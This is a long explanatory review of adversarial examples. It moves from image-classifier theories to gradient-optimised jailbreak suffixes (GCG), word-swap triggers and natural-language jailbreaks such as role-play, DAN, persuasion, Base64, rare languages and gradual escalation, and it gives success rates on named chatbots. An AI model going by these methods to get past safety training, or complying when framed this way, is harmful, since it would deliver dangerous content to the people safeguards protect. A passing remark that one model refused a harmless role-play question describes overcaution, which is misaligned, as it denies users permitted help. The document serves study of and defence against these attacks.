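Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected to the linear explanation in 2016. According to Mouton's summary, they showed that linear classifiers are often not vulnerable, and that when they are, the altered pictures look very different from those that fool deep networks. They attributed the vulnerability to decision boundaries that pass too close to the data. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) explains their argument using a linear classifier that separates images of 2s from images of 3s. Training can tilt its boundary away from the one a nearest-centroid classifier would use. When the data hardly vary in most directions, overfitting tilts the boundary until it lies close to the images.

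This is a fair objection to the claim that linearity alone is enough, since anyone can see the changes that made the logistic regression fail on nearly all the 3s and 7s. But overfitting can't be the only cause of tilting, because the best possible boundary in the two-feature example is also tilted.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity directly, using an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line between two inputs. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many. For normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length in a random direction, so adversarial directions tended to be less linear than random ones.

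They concede that the attack doesn't need a single flat piece, only a gradient that stays reasonably constant. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. This is their strongest result, but it isn't quite conclusive, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient. An error of 250% could mean that the gradient changed direction, or that it grew to three and a half times its size without turning, which would help the attacker.

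The same paper found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same change in input, so they were more linear. If too much linearity were the whole problem, they should have been less linear.

Levine's lecture, however, includes maps that David Warde-Farley, Papernot and Goodfellow made by moving an image along an adversarial direction and a random one at once. The label changed cleanly at some distance along the adversarial direction and varied little along the random one, as it would if the boundary were mostly flat. The maps and the count of pieces can both be right, because a boundary can cross many small pieces and still look flat from a distance. The one-step attack rarely produced a chosen ImageNet label, while the iterative version nearly always did, so the linear approximation seems useful but rough.

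### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues begin by observing that natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static. Natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that typically has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the space around it. At any point on this surface, far more directions lead off it than lead to other natural images.

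Training uses only images that lie on the surface. According to Shamir and colleagues, this lets the network keep its decision boundary close to the surface. Early in training, the boundary moves in until it nearly coincides with the surface. It then slowly forms shallow dimples, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. These dimples are enough to get the labels right because the network's confidence changes steeply in the directions that lead off the surface. But an attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image only a tiny distance off the surface.

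This explains why the perturbation that turns a cat into guacamole doesn't look green and mushy. It hardly moves the image towards real pictures of guacamole. To test the idea, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) and split perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, the part along the surface faintly opened the loops of the 8, as a person would. But in the examples they show, that part barely affected the network's scores, while the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label by itself.

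They also tracked the average distance between CIFAR-10 test images and the boundary during training. It dropped quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, as they predicted, though it was already small before training began. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain transfer. It also can't account for all adversarial examples by their leaving the surface, since David Stutz and colleagues found some in 2019 that stay on it, which they regarded as ordinary classification errors.

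The dimpled manifold explanation is closer to the linear one than the drawings suggest, because a steep slope in directions where images hardly vary is the same as a large weight on a low-noise feature, like feature B in the earlier example.

### Patterns that people do not notice

The most surprising experiment is by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who published it in 2019 as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified version with two classes:

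1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Use it to make an adversarial version of every training image, so that it labels the cats guacamole and the guacamole cats.
3. Train a new network from scratch on only these altered images, with the wrong labels.

During training, the new network never sees a picture that looks like a cat and is labeled "cat". Yet it correctly labels a large share of the cats in unaltered photographs. The visible shapes in its training data never matched the labels, so it must have learned to recognize cats from the perturbations.

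Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the class. A network trained for accuracy will use any predictive pattern, so an attacker can alter these without changing the ones people rely on.

The 10,000-pixel example helps explain this. If we move every picture by 0.1 per pixel towards the other class and swap all the labels, each picture will have exactly the statistics of its new class. A new classifier trained on these pictures will therefore learn the original boundary, even though nobody could see that the pictures had changed.

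Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically. The attack pushes all the cat images slightly off the surface on one side and all the guacamole images slightly off on the other. The new network fits its boundary to these shifted images, so its boundary ends up nearly the same as the old network's. They say this doesn't necessarily contradict the account by Ilyas and colleagues, but the two accounts differ on the source of what the new network learns. In the geometric account, it could come from the first network, which was trained on correct labels. If the patterns are in the photographs themselves, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, separately trained networks should learn the same ones. That would explain why attacks transfer between networks, which the dimpled manifold account does not.

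### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suggested in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that high-dimensional geometry makes even very accurate classifiers vulnerable. In many dimensions, most of the points in a region can lie close to its edge, so a classifier with very few errors may still have an error near almost every image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that, under certain assumptions about how images are distributed, adversarial examples exist for every classifier, including one that makes no ordinary mistakes.

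The relevance of these proofs depends on their assumptions. As far as anyone has shown, tiny perturbations don't fool people classifying photographs, which suggests that natural images don't make every system that classifies them vulnerable. According to the 2026 review, earlier work had not examined what happens when the resolution of images rises but their content stays the same. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, and concludes that most of them are vulnerable.

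*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that researchers still haven't agreed on a cause. It proposes that the set of inputs a network treats as belonging to a class has far too many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar in 2014 when they fed a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise. The network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. If a network classifies that much noise as digits, it isn't surprising that some of the images it classifies as a 7 differ only slightly from a picture of a 3.

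### What could apply to language models

Language models, like image networks, mostly multiply by weights and add. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and small changes to those numbers could add up just as changes to pixels do. But someone typing a prompt can't make such small changes, because replacing one token with another usually changes its numbers by a lot. So the arithmetic of ε*mn* may describe how a language model responds internally, but it doesn't give someone typing a prompt a way to attack it. If a chatbot accepts images, an attacker can still make small changes to the pixels.

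The centroid proof only partly applies to language models. They also end in a softmax layer, which is used to choose the next token, and moving the features towards a token's weights tends to make that token more likely. However, the theorem needs the second-to-last layer to be nearly as wide as the number of classes. A language model's classes are its tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, while that layer is typically a few thousand numbers wide. A harmful answer is also a long sequence of tokens rather than one class, so the last layer has no single reference point for it.

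The idea of non-robust features transfers most easily to prompts because it requires only that training reward whatever patterns predict the right output. It doesn't depend on pixels or on small changes. If harmful requests in the safety training data tend to share certain wording, a model could learn to refuse the wording rather than the harm, and a request phrased another way might get through.

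## What happened when gradient attacks were tried on text?

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't adjust a word by a small amount, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list with nothing halfway between two entries. The list for Meta's early Llama models has about 32,000 tokens.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, can be changed gradually, so an attacker with white-box access can adjust them as if they were pixels. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such attacks as fairly trivial. But the adjusted numbers usually don't correspond to any token, and public chatbots don't let users enter embeddings.

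That leaves replacing whole tokens, and a gradient is a poor guide to such large steps. Suppose the attacker wants to lower a loss of (*x* − 0.2)², and *x* starts at 0, where the slope is −0.4. If *x* is a pixel, the attacker can move it to 0.1. The slope predicts a fall of 0.04, and the loss falls by 0.03. If *x* belongs to a token and the nearest alternative is at 1, the slope predicts a fall of 0.4, but the loss rises by 0.6. Testing every combination isn't possible, since there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 20 tokens from a list of 32,000.

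Readers can also see nearly any word replacement, whereas a change to an image's pixels can be too small to notice. This caused particular trouble for attacks on text classifiers. Replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review may change the classifier's label from positive to negative, but the new label is correct.

### Word swaps and trigger phrases

One early workaround was to use the gradient to rank possible swaps. *HotFlip* (2017) did this to attack a classifier that read text one character at a time, and sometimes a single changed character was enough to cause a mistake. The same idea works for words. The attacker represents each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's position. Replacing word *a* with word *b* moves the 1 from one position to the other, so the estimated change in the loss is:

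change in loss ≈ *g*ᵇ − *g*ᵃ

Here *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ are the gradient's entries for the two words. Computing the gradient once gives an estimate for every possible swap. The word version in *OutFlip* (2021) allows a swap only if the two words are similar enough and are the same part of speech. These conditions limit changes to the text as ε limits changes to an image, though less precisely.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for short phrases that would cause a model to make a mistake when added to any input. They tested one on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. On pairs where it does follow, the phrase cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Wallace and colleagues needed one model's gradients to find the phrases, which also worked on other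 models.

Most of these phrases were ungrammatical, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced more natural phrases to show that such attacks could be harder to detect than people had thought.

### Too weak to test a chatbot

By 2023 the obvious targets were chatbots with safety training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three open models. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens, and it succeeded if the model's output contained a particular toxic word or phrase. When those tokens came after the user's question, ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training. On Vicuna, a chatbot trained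 to avoid toxic output, it succeeded 8% of the time.

The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a few preceding words can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers found such cases by brute force, then gave the attacks the same task. ARCA solved 11% of the cases and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against a chatbot can't show that it is safe.

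Carlini and colleagues had more success attacking through images. They used projected gradient descent on four open models that accept pictures as well as text, and got the toxic output they wanted every time. These models convert a picture into embeddings for the language model, so an attacker can adjust the embeddings almost continuously by changing pixels. Evidently, some inputs could still produce harmful output after safety training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect.

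### Adversarial suffixes

Zou and colleagues published a better search method the following month. They left the harmful request unchanged and added an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens that mostly looks like nonsense. Unlike an attack on a classifier, the attack had no correct label to preserve, so the suffix could be any string of tokens.

They still needed a goal that a computer could optimise. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both papers, explains the difficulty in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: there is no known formula that equals 1 when an answer gives bomb-making instructions and 0 when it doesn't. Zou and colleagues used a substitute, the probability that the answer would begin by agreeing to the request. For a request *r*, a suffix *s* and an agreeable opening *t*, they looked for the suffix that minimised:

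loss = −log p(*t* | *r*, *s*)

The opening is usually enough, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The opening also had to repeat the request, because otherwise the search might have found a suffix that changed the subject and led the model to answer something else.

Zou and colleagues used gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, because the gradient estimates could be badly wrong. They then ran the model on a sample of the shortlist to find the replacement that lowered the loss most. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), closely resembled the earlier AutoPrompt, but at each step it considered replacements throughout the suffix instead of at one position.

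"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" introduced AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful instructions. Its attack used 25 of the instructions to build one suffix for each open model. When added to 100 other instructions, the suffix worked on 98% of them for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, worked on 35% for the Llama model. A response counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes took human judgment to decide.

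They then tried suffixes built on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, against closed chatbots whose gradients they couldn't compute. These are the success rates on 388 requests:

| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
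| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is generous to the attacker. It counts a request if any of three short suffixes worked, or a long one made by joining them together. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight replies each time and needed only one to comply. (Elsewhere the paper gives the GPT-4 figure as 53.6%.)

One author also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending no more than 30 seconds on each and leaving the optimised suffix unchanged. Nearly all of them then worked.

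### Why the suffixes transferred

The suffixes probably worked on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues note that image attacks transfer much better between models related by this kind of training, called distillation, than between independent ones. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, much as separately trained image networks may learn the same non-robust features. In a later account, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they still say the reasons are not fully understood.

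Improving a suffix against the models used to build it did not always make it work better on others. In one run, success against other models rose during the first half, then fell as the suffix became too specific to the models it was built on.

Some suffixes are also much stronger than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) built 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma model, each designed for a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of the other requests tested, and some on far more. The paper links this to attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token affects the processing of later ones. According to a summary in *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026), the strongest suffixes dominate the last few positions before the answer begins.

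Suffixes transferred less reliably than the 2023 results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built three suffixes on each of the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried them on 13 open models. They judged responses with Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, because they considered the earlier string-matching method unreliable. On average the suffixes had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three using preferences between answers, but had trained Vicuna only on examples of good answers. Even suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version of that model.

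Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of GCG suffixes to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched by then. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on many models, not that such suffixes can't exist.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found a similar split among five open models, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Suffixes built on the other models worked on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, 0% to 5% of requests to Qwen2.5, and none of the requests to Llama 2. An attack counted as a success if its tokens worked either before or after the request, so testing only one position doesn't explain the low figures. Vicuna was an unusually easy target, and much of the early evidence came from it.

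### Why readable prompts overtook them

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with readable prompts in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, using simulated AI agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. An attack succeeded only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, so the result did not depend on judging the text. Across 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, GCG succeeded 23% to 24% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Readable instructions, which GPT-5 wrote and revised without access to the target's gradients, succeeded about 45% of the time.

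The readable attacks were also quicker to produce. Against a single task, a GCG run took about 1.5 hours on an expensive data-centre chip, and a readable attack took 0.6 hours. For an injection meant to work across many tasks, GCG took 21.9 hours and the readable attack took 2.4.

Once a search has found working suffixes, later attacks can need much less computation. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small model on 1,686 existing suffixes to generate new ones in a fraction of a second. They generated many suffixes for each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, both old models by November 2026.

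Faster attacks still produce suffixes that look unnatural. A filter can check a text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, and strings of unrelated tokens tend to score very high. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes comparing only attacks that stay under a perplexity limit, much as researchers limit pixel changes when comparing attacks on images. It measures perplexity by how rare short runs of tokens are in ordinary text. Readable prompts have a big advantage under such a limit.

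Newer closed models have mostly resisted suffixes developed on open ones. Hofer and colleagues tested other models with GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable, at up to 7.7%. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that its improved suffix method reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

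Some evidence points the other way. *SlotGCG* (2026), which spreads the added tokens through the prompt, reports transfer to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at rates similar to or higher than those of the 2023 suffixes. Readable prompts don't always succeed, either. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that every earlier attack it tested scored 0% on GPT-5, including two that use readable prompts. Its own method, which tries to keep the prompt coherent and faithful to the request's meaning, reached 18.67%.

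Gradient attacks can often fail even with full access to the target model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers to AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the models come from three developers and differ in many other ways, including their safety training. The runs were also fairly short.

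The way success was judged affected the measured success rate almost as much as the choice of model. When Tan and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the rate rose from 62.6% to 93.3% on the Qwen model and from 39.9% to 68.7% on the Llama model. High rates in older papers that looked only for refusal phrases may therefore be inflated.

It isn't clear how much the gradients helped. When Hofer and colleagues chose the candidate tokens at random and left the rest of GCG unchanged, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on two of the task groups, compared with 25% using gradients. The method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also searches by making random changes and keeping those that help. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can build a prompt using several models that split text into tokens differently, which gradient methods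 usually can't do.

Better algorithms may still make gradient attacks on text more effective. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised gradient attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open-weight safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The new attacks still needed white-box access.

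## How do attacks written in ordinary language work?

Prompts that people write mean something, so their success is easier to explain than that of a computed suffix, which can work without anybody knowing why. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt studied prompts that early ChatGPT users had shared, added some of their own, and traced the prompts' success to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots.

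### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes one weakness that these attacks exploit as competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to comply because that instruction is harmless in itself, and text that opens this way rarely goes on to refuse. Zou and colleagues use computation to find suffixes meant to produce the same kind of opening.

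The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training uses far fewer examples than its general training, which covers a large part of the internet, so the model can learn skills that its safety training doesn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read requests written in Base64, but its safety training had probably never included one.

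Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. These are some of the success rates:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Model must open with an agreement | 22% | 0% |
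| Control: model must open with a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The controls are the best evidence for competing objectives. They are about as long and odd as the attacks, but they don't set one goal against another, and they mostly failed. The numbers are small, though. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on seven requests, and its control, the greeting, worked on two.

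The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read Base64. It gave unclear answers to 91% of the encoded requests and harmful ones to only 3%. A disguised request can work only if the model is capable enough to understand it.

The best attacks also worked on 317 requests that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the top three attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

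Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless question framed as role-play. Other attacks still worked on it, so Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks is not enough. They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between goals would remain and safety training would have to cover each new skill.

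### Refusal inside the model

Wei and colleagues could only test commercial models from the outside. Researchers have since used open-weight models to study what happens inside a model when it refuses a request.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a chat model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction. When they removed that direction from the model's internal state, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Someone who can only type prompts can't remove the direction directly, but a prompt that keeps the model's internal state from moving in that direction should have a similar effect.

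A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects on its behaviour. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a signal for harm from a signal for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the harm signal is still present but the model doesn't refuse.

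*HARC* (2026) measured both signals while a model read three kinds of jailbreak. A role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. A prompt disguised as programming code lowered both, so it looked much like a harmless prompt. These two results fit Wei and colleagues' explanation fairly well. In the role-play, the model detects the harm but another goal takes priority, while in the code it seems not to detect the harm at all. The third kind, which another language model had written, fits less well. It made the request look harmless, but the model complied even though the refusal signal was still active.

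### Two tests on newer models

Most of the founding studies used models that developers have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 tried several kinds of attack on newer models. Their figures look so different that the studies need some introduction.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, rewrote 81 harmful requests in 13 ways and sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each technique by giving 1 point for an answer with everything the attacker wanted, two thirds for an answer with most of it, and one third for a refusal that included a few details. The weighted score across the study was 52.7%, but only 22.6% of attempts got a full answer.

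*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful. This standard is much stricter, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared directly.

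### Role-play and fiction

In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who would not refuse, or places the request inside a story. The request itself can stay the same. The attack uses competing objectives, since the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the model's training to refuse.

The best-known jailbreak character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites during ChatGPT's first year or so. The prompts averaged 555 tokens and often combined role-play with other tricks. The researchers tested them on six models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more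 than 240 days. However, some of the restricted areas were fairly mild, including the two with the highest success rates across the six models, political lobbying and legal opinions.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had models play a different character for each kind of harm, such as an aggressive propagandist for disinformation. This raised the share of GPT-4's answers that a judge model classified as harmful from 0.23% to 42.48%, and the share of Claude 2's from 1.40% to 61.03%. The increases are less dramatic than they look because some of the questions were innocuous, such as how someone might spread a point of view, and a model without a character could answer them harmlessly rather than refuse.

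The famous prompts rarely work on the strongest models now. Franco tried six fixed tricks, including a DAN-style role and a request for an encyclopedia article. Across all six, 0.17% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

Fiction adapted to the request works better. In the tests by Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, presenting a request as research for a story raised the weighted score from 7% to 54% on GPT-5, from 7% to 35% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 21% to 83% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of this came from partial information. Fiction and three similar framings together got full answers only 7%, 3% and 33% of the time on the three models, respectively. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of AI tutors, also found role-play generally more effective than the four other methods tested, on models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

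### Claimed authority and persuasion

A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to comply. The attacker may claim to be a researcher, cite an expert or appeal to the model's sympathy. This also exploits competing objectives, because developers want chatbots to help people who have good reasons for asking, but a chatbot usually can't check whether the reasons are true.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, marketing and related fields. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any technique on the list. Within ten tries, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

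That experiment did not separate the effect of persuasion from the effects of making a request longer and more elaborate. A group led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tried to do so by comparing each persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacked the persuasion. They tested seven principles from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was a member of the group.

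In the preliminary study for *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. To test the authority principle, for example, both prompts said that someone had promised the model would help. When that person was a famous AI developer rather than a man who knew nothing about AI, compliance with the insult request rose from 32% to 72%.

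The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), was larger and used newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation asked for help making a regulated drug or a chemical used to make one. With three models, six substances, seven principles, two versions of each prompt and 500 conversations for each combination, there were 126,000 conversations in all. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%:

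| Principle | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has already agreed to something smaller) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the request comes from a family member) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (other people do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 24% | 31% |

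Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Reasoning did not make the models immune, though it sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

This is good evidence that persuasion has an effect of its own, but the 35.3% and 51.3% figures don't measure how often models help people make drugs in general. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes an effect easier to see. They also used the companies' smaller models.

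Compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the setting of the prompt, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion. The scarcity prompts, for instance, imitated a message from one program to another, and more than half of them worked even when nothing was about to run out. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the results depend so much on how each one is worded.

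Among the largest models, a single persuasive rewrite worked on 3.00% of Franco's requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% of those to Fable 5 and 7.63% of those to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. A different attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the increase. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Anyone Can Jailbreak* that posing as an expert no longer works on the most recent models, but later results suggest that this was too optimistic, or at least depended on the examples they tried. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as graduate research got a harmful answer from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first attempt.

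### Encodings and rare languages

The attacker can also keep the request's meaning but change how it is written, by encoding it, splitting up its sensitive words or translating it into a language with little text online. These disguises exploit mismatched generalisation, so they work only if the model can read them and its safety training didn't cover them.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The attack worked on 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried each request in four rare languages, and needed only one to work, would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

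For the attack to work, GPT-4 also had to understand the language. In Hmong, two thirds of its responses were unclear, often because it translated the request or named the language instead of answering. The harmful answers it gave were less detailed than those from a popular English role-play prompt.

Yong and colleagues also retried Base64 on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, where it worked on 0.19% of requests. Wei and colleagues had recorded a 34% success rate on an earlier version, using different requests, so OpenAI had probably fixed this weakness within months.

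Well-known encodings have worked poorly since then. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found that swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, or splitting a request into pieces, scored slightly lower than asking directly on all three models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes pointed out the trick when it refused. Franco's six fixed tricks, which included Base64, ciphers, splitting and role-play, had success rates of 0.17% and 0.04%. Wei and colleagues had expected more capable models to have more gaps of this kind, but safety training seems to have caught up, at least with publicly known encodings.

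The effect of writing prompts in rare languages is less settled. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an early multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and answers in ten languages. It compared the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was less than one percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. It was larger for some open-weight models, reaching 17.4 points for a small Llama model.

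But those three rare languages have tens of millions of speakers or more. *LSR* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. These figures are rough because the test used only 14 requests per language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar gap for GPT-4o mini, with attacks succeeding 41% of the time in Yoruba and 18% in English, but no gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also found that Aya 101 looked safer in Yoruba than in English, mostly because the model couldn't understand the requests.

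### Gradual escalation

In a conversation, an attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which needs to look harmful. In *Crescendo*, the best-known version, the attacker opens with an innocent question about a related subject and then asks the model to build on its own replies. Russinovich and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They compare it with the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one. In their example, the model ends up writing an article that spreads misinformation, although the user hardly mentions misinformation.

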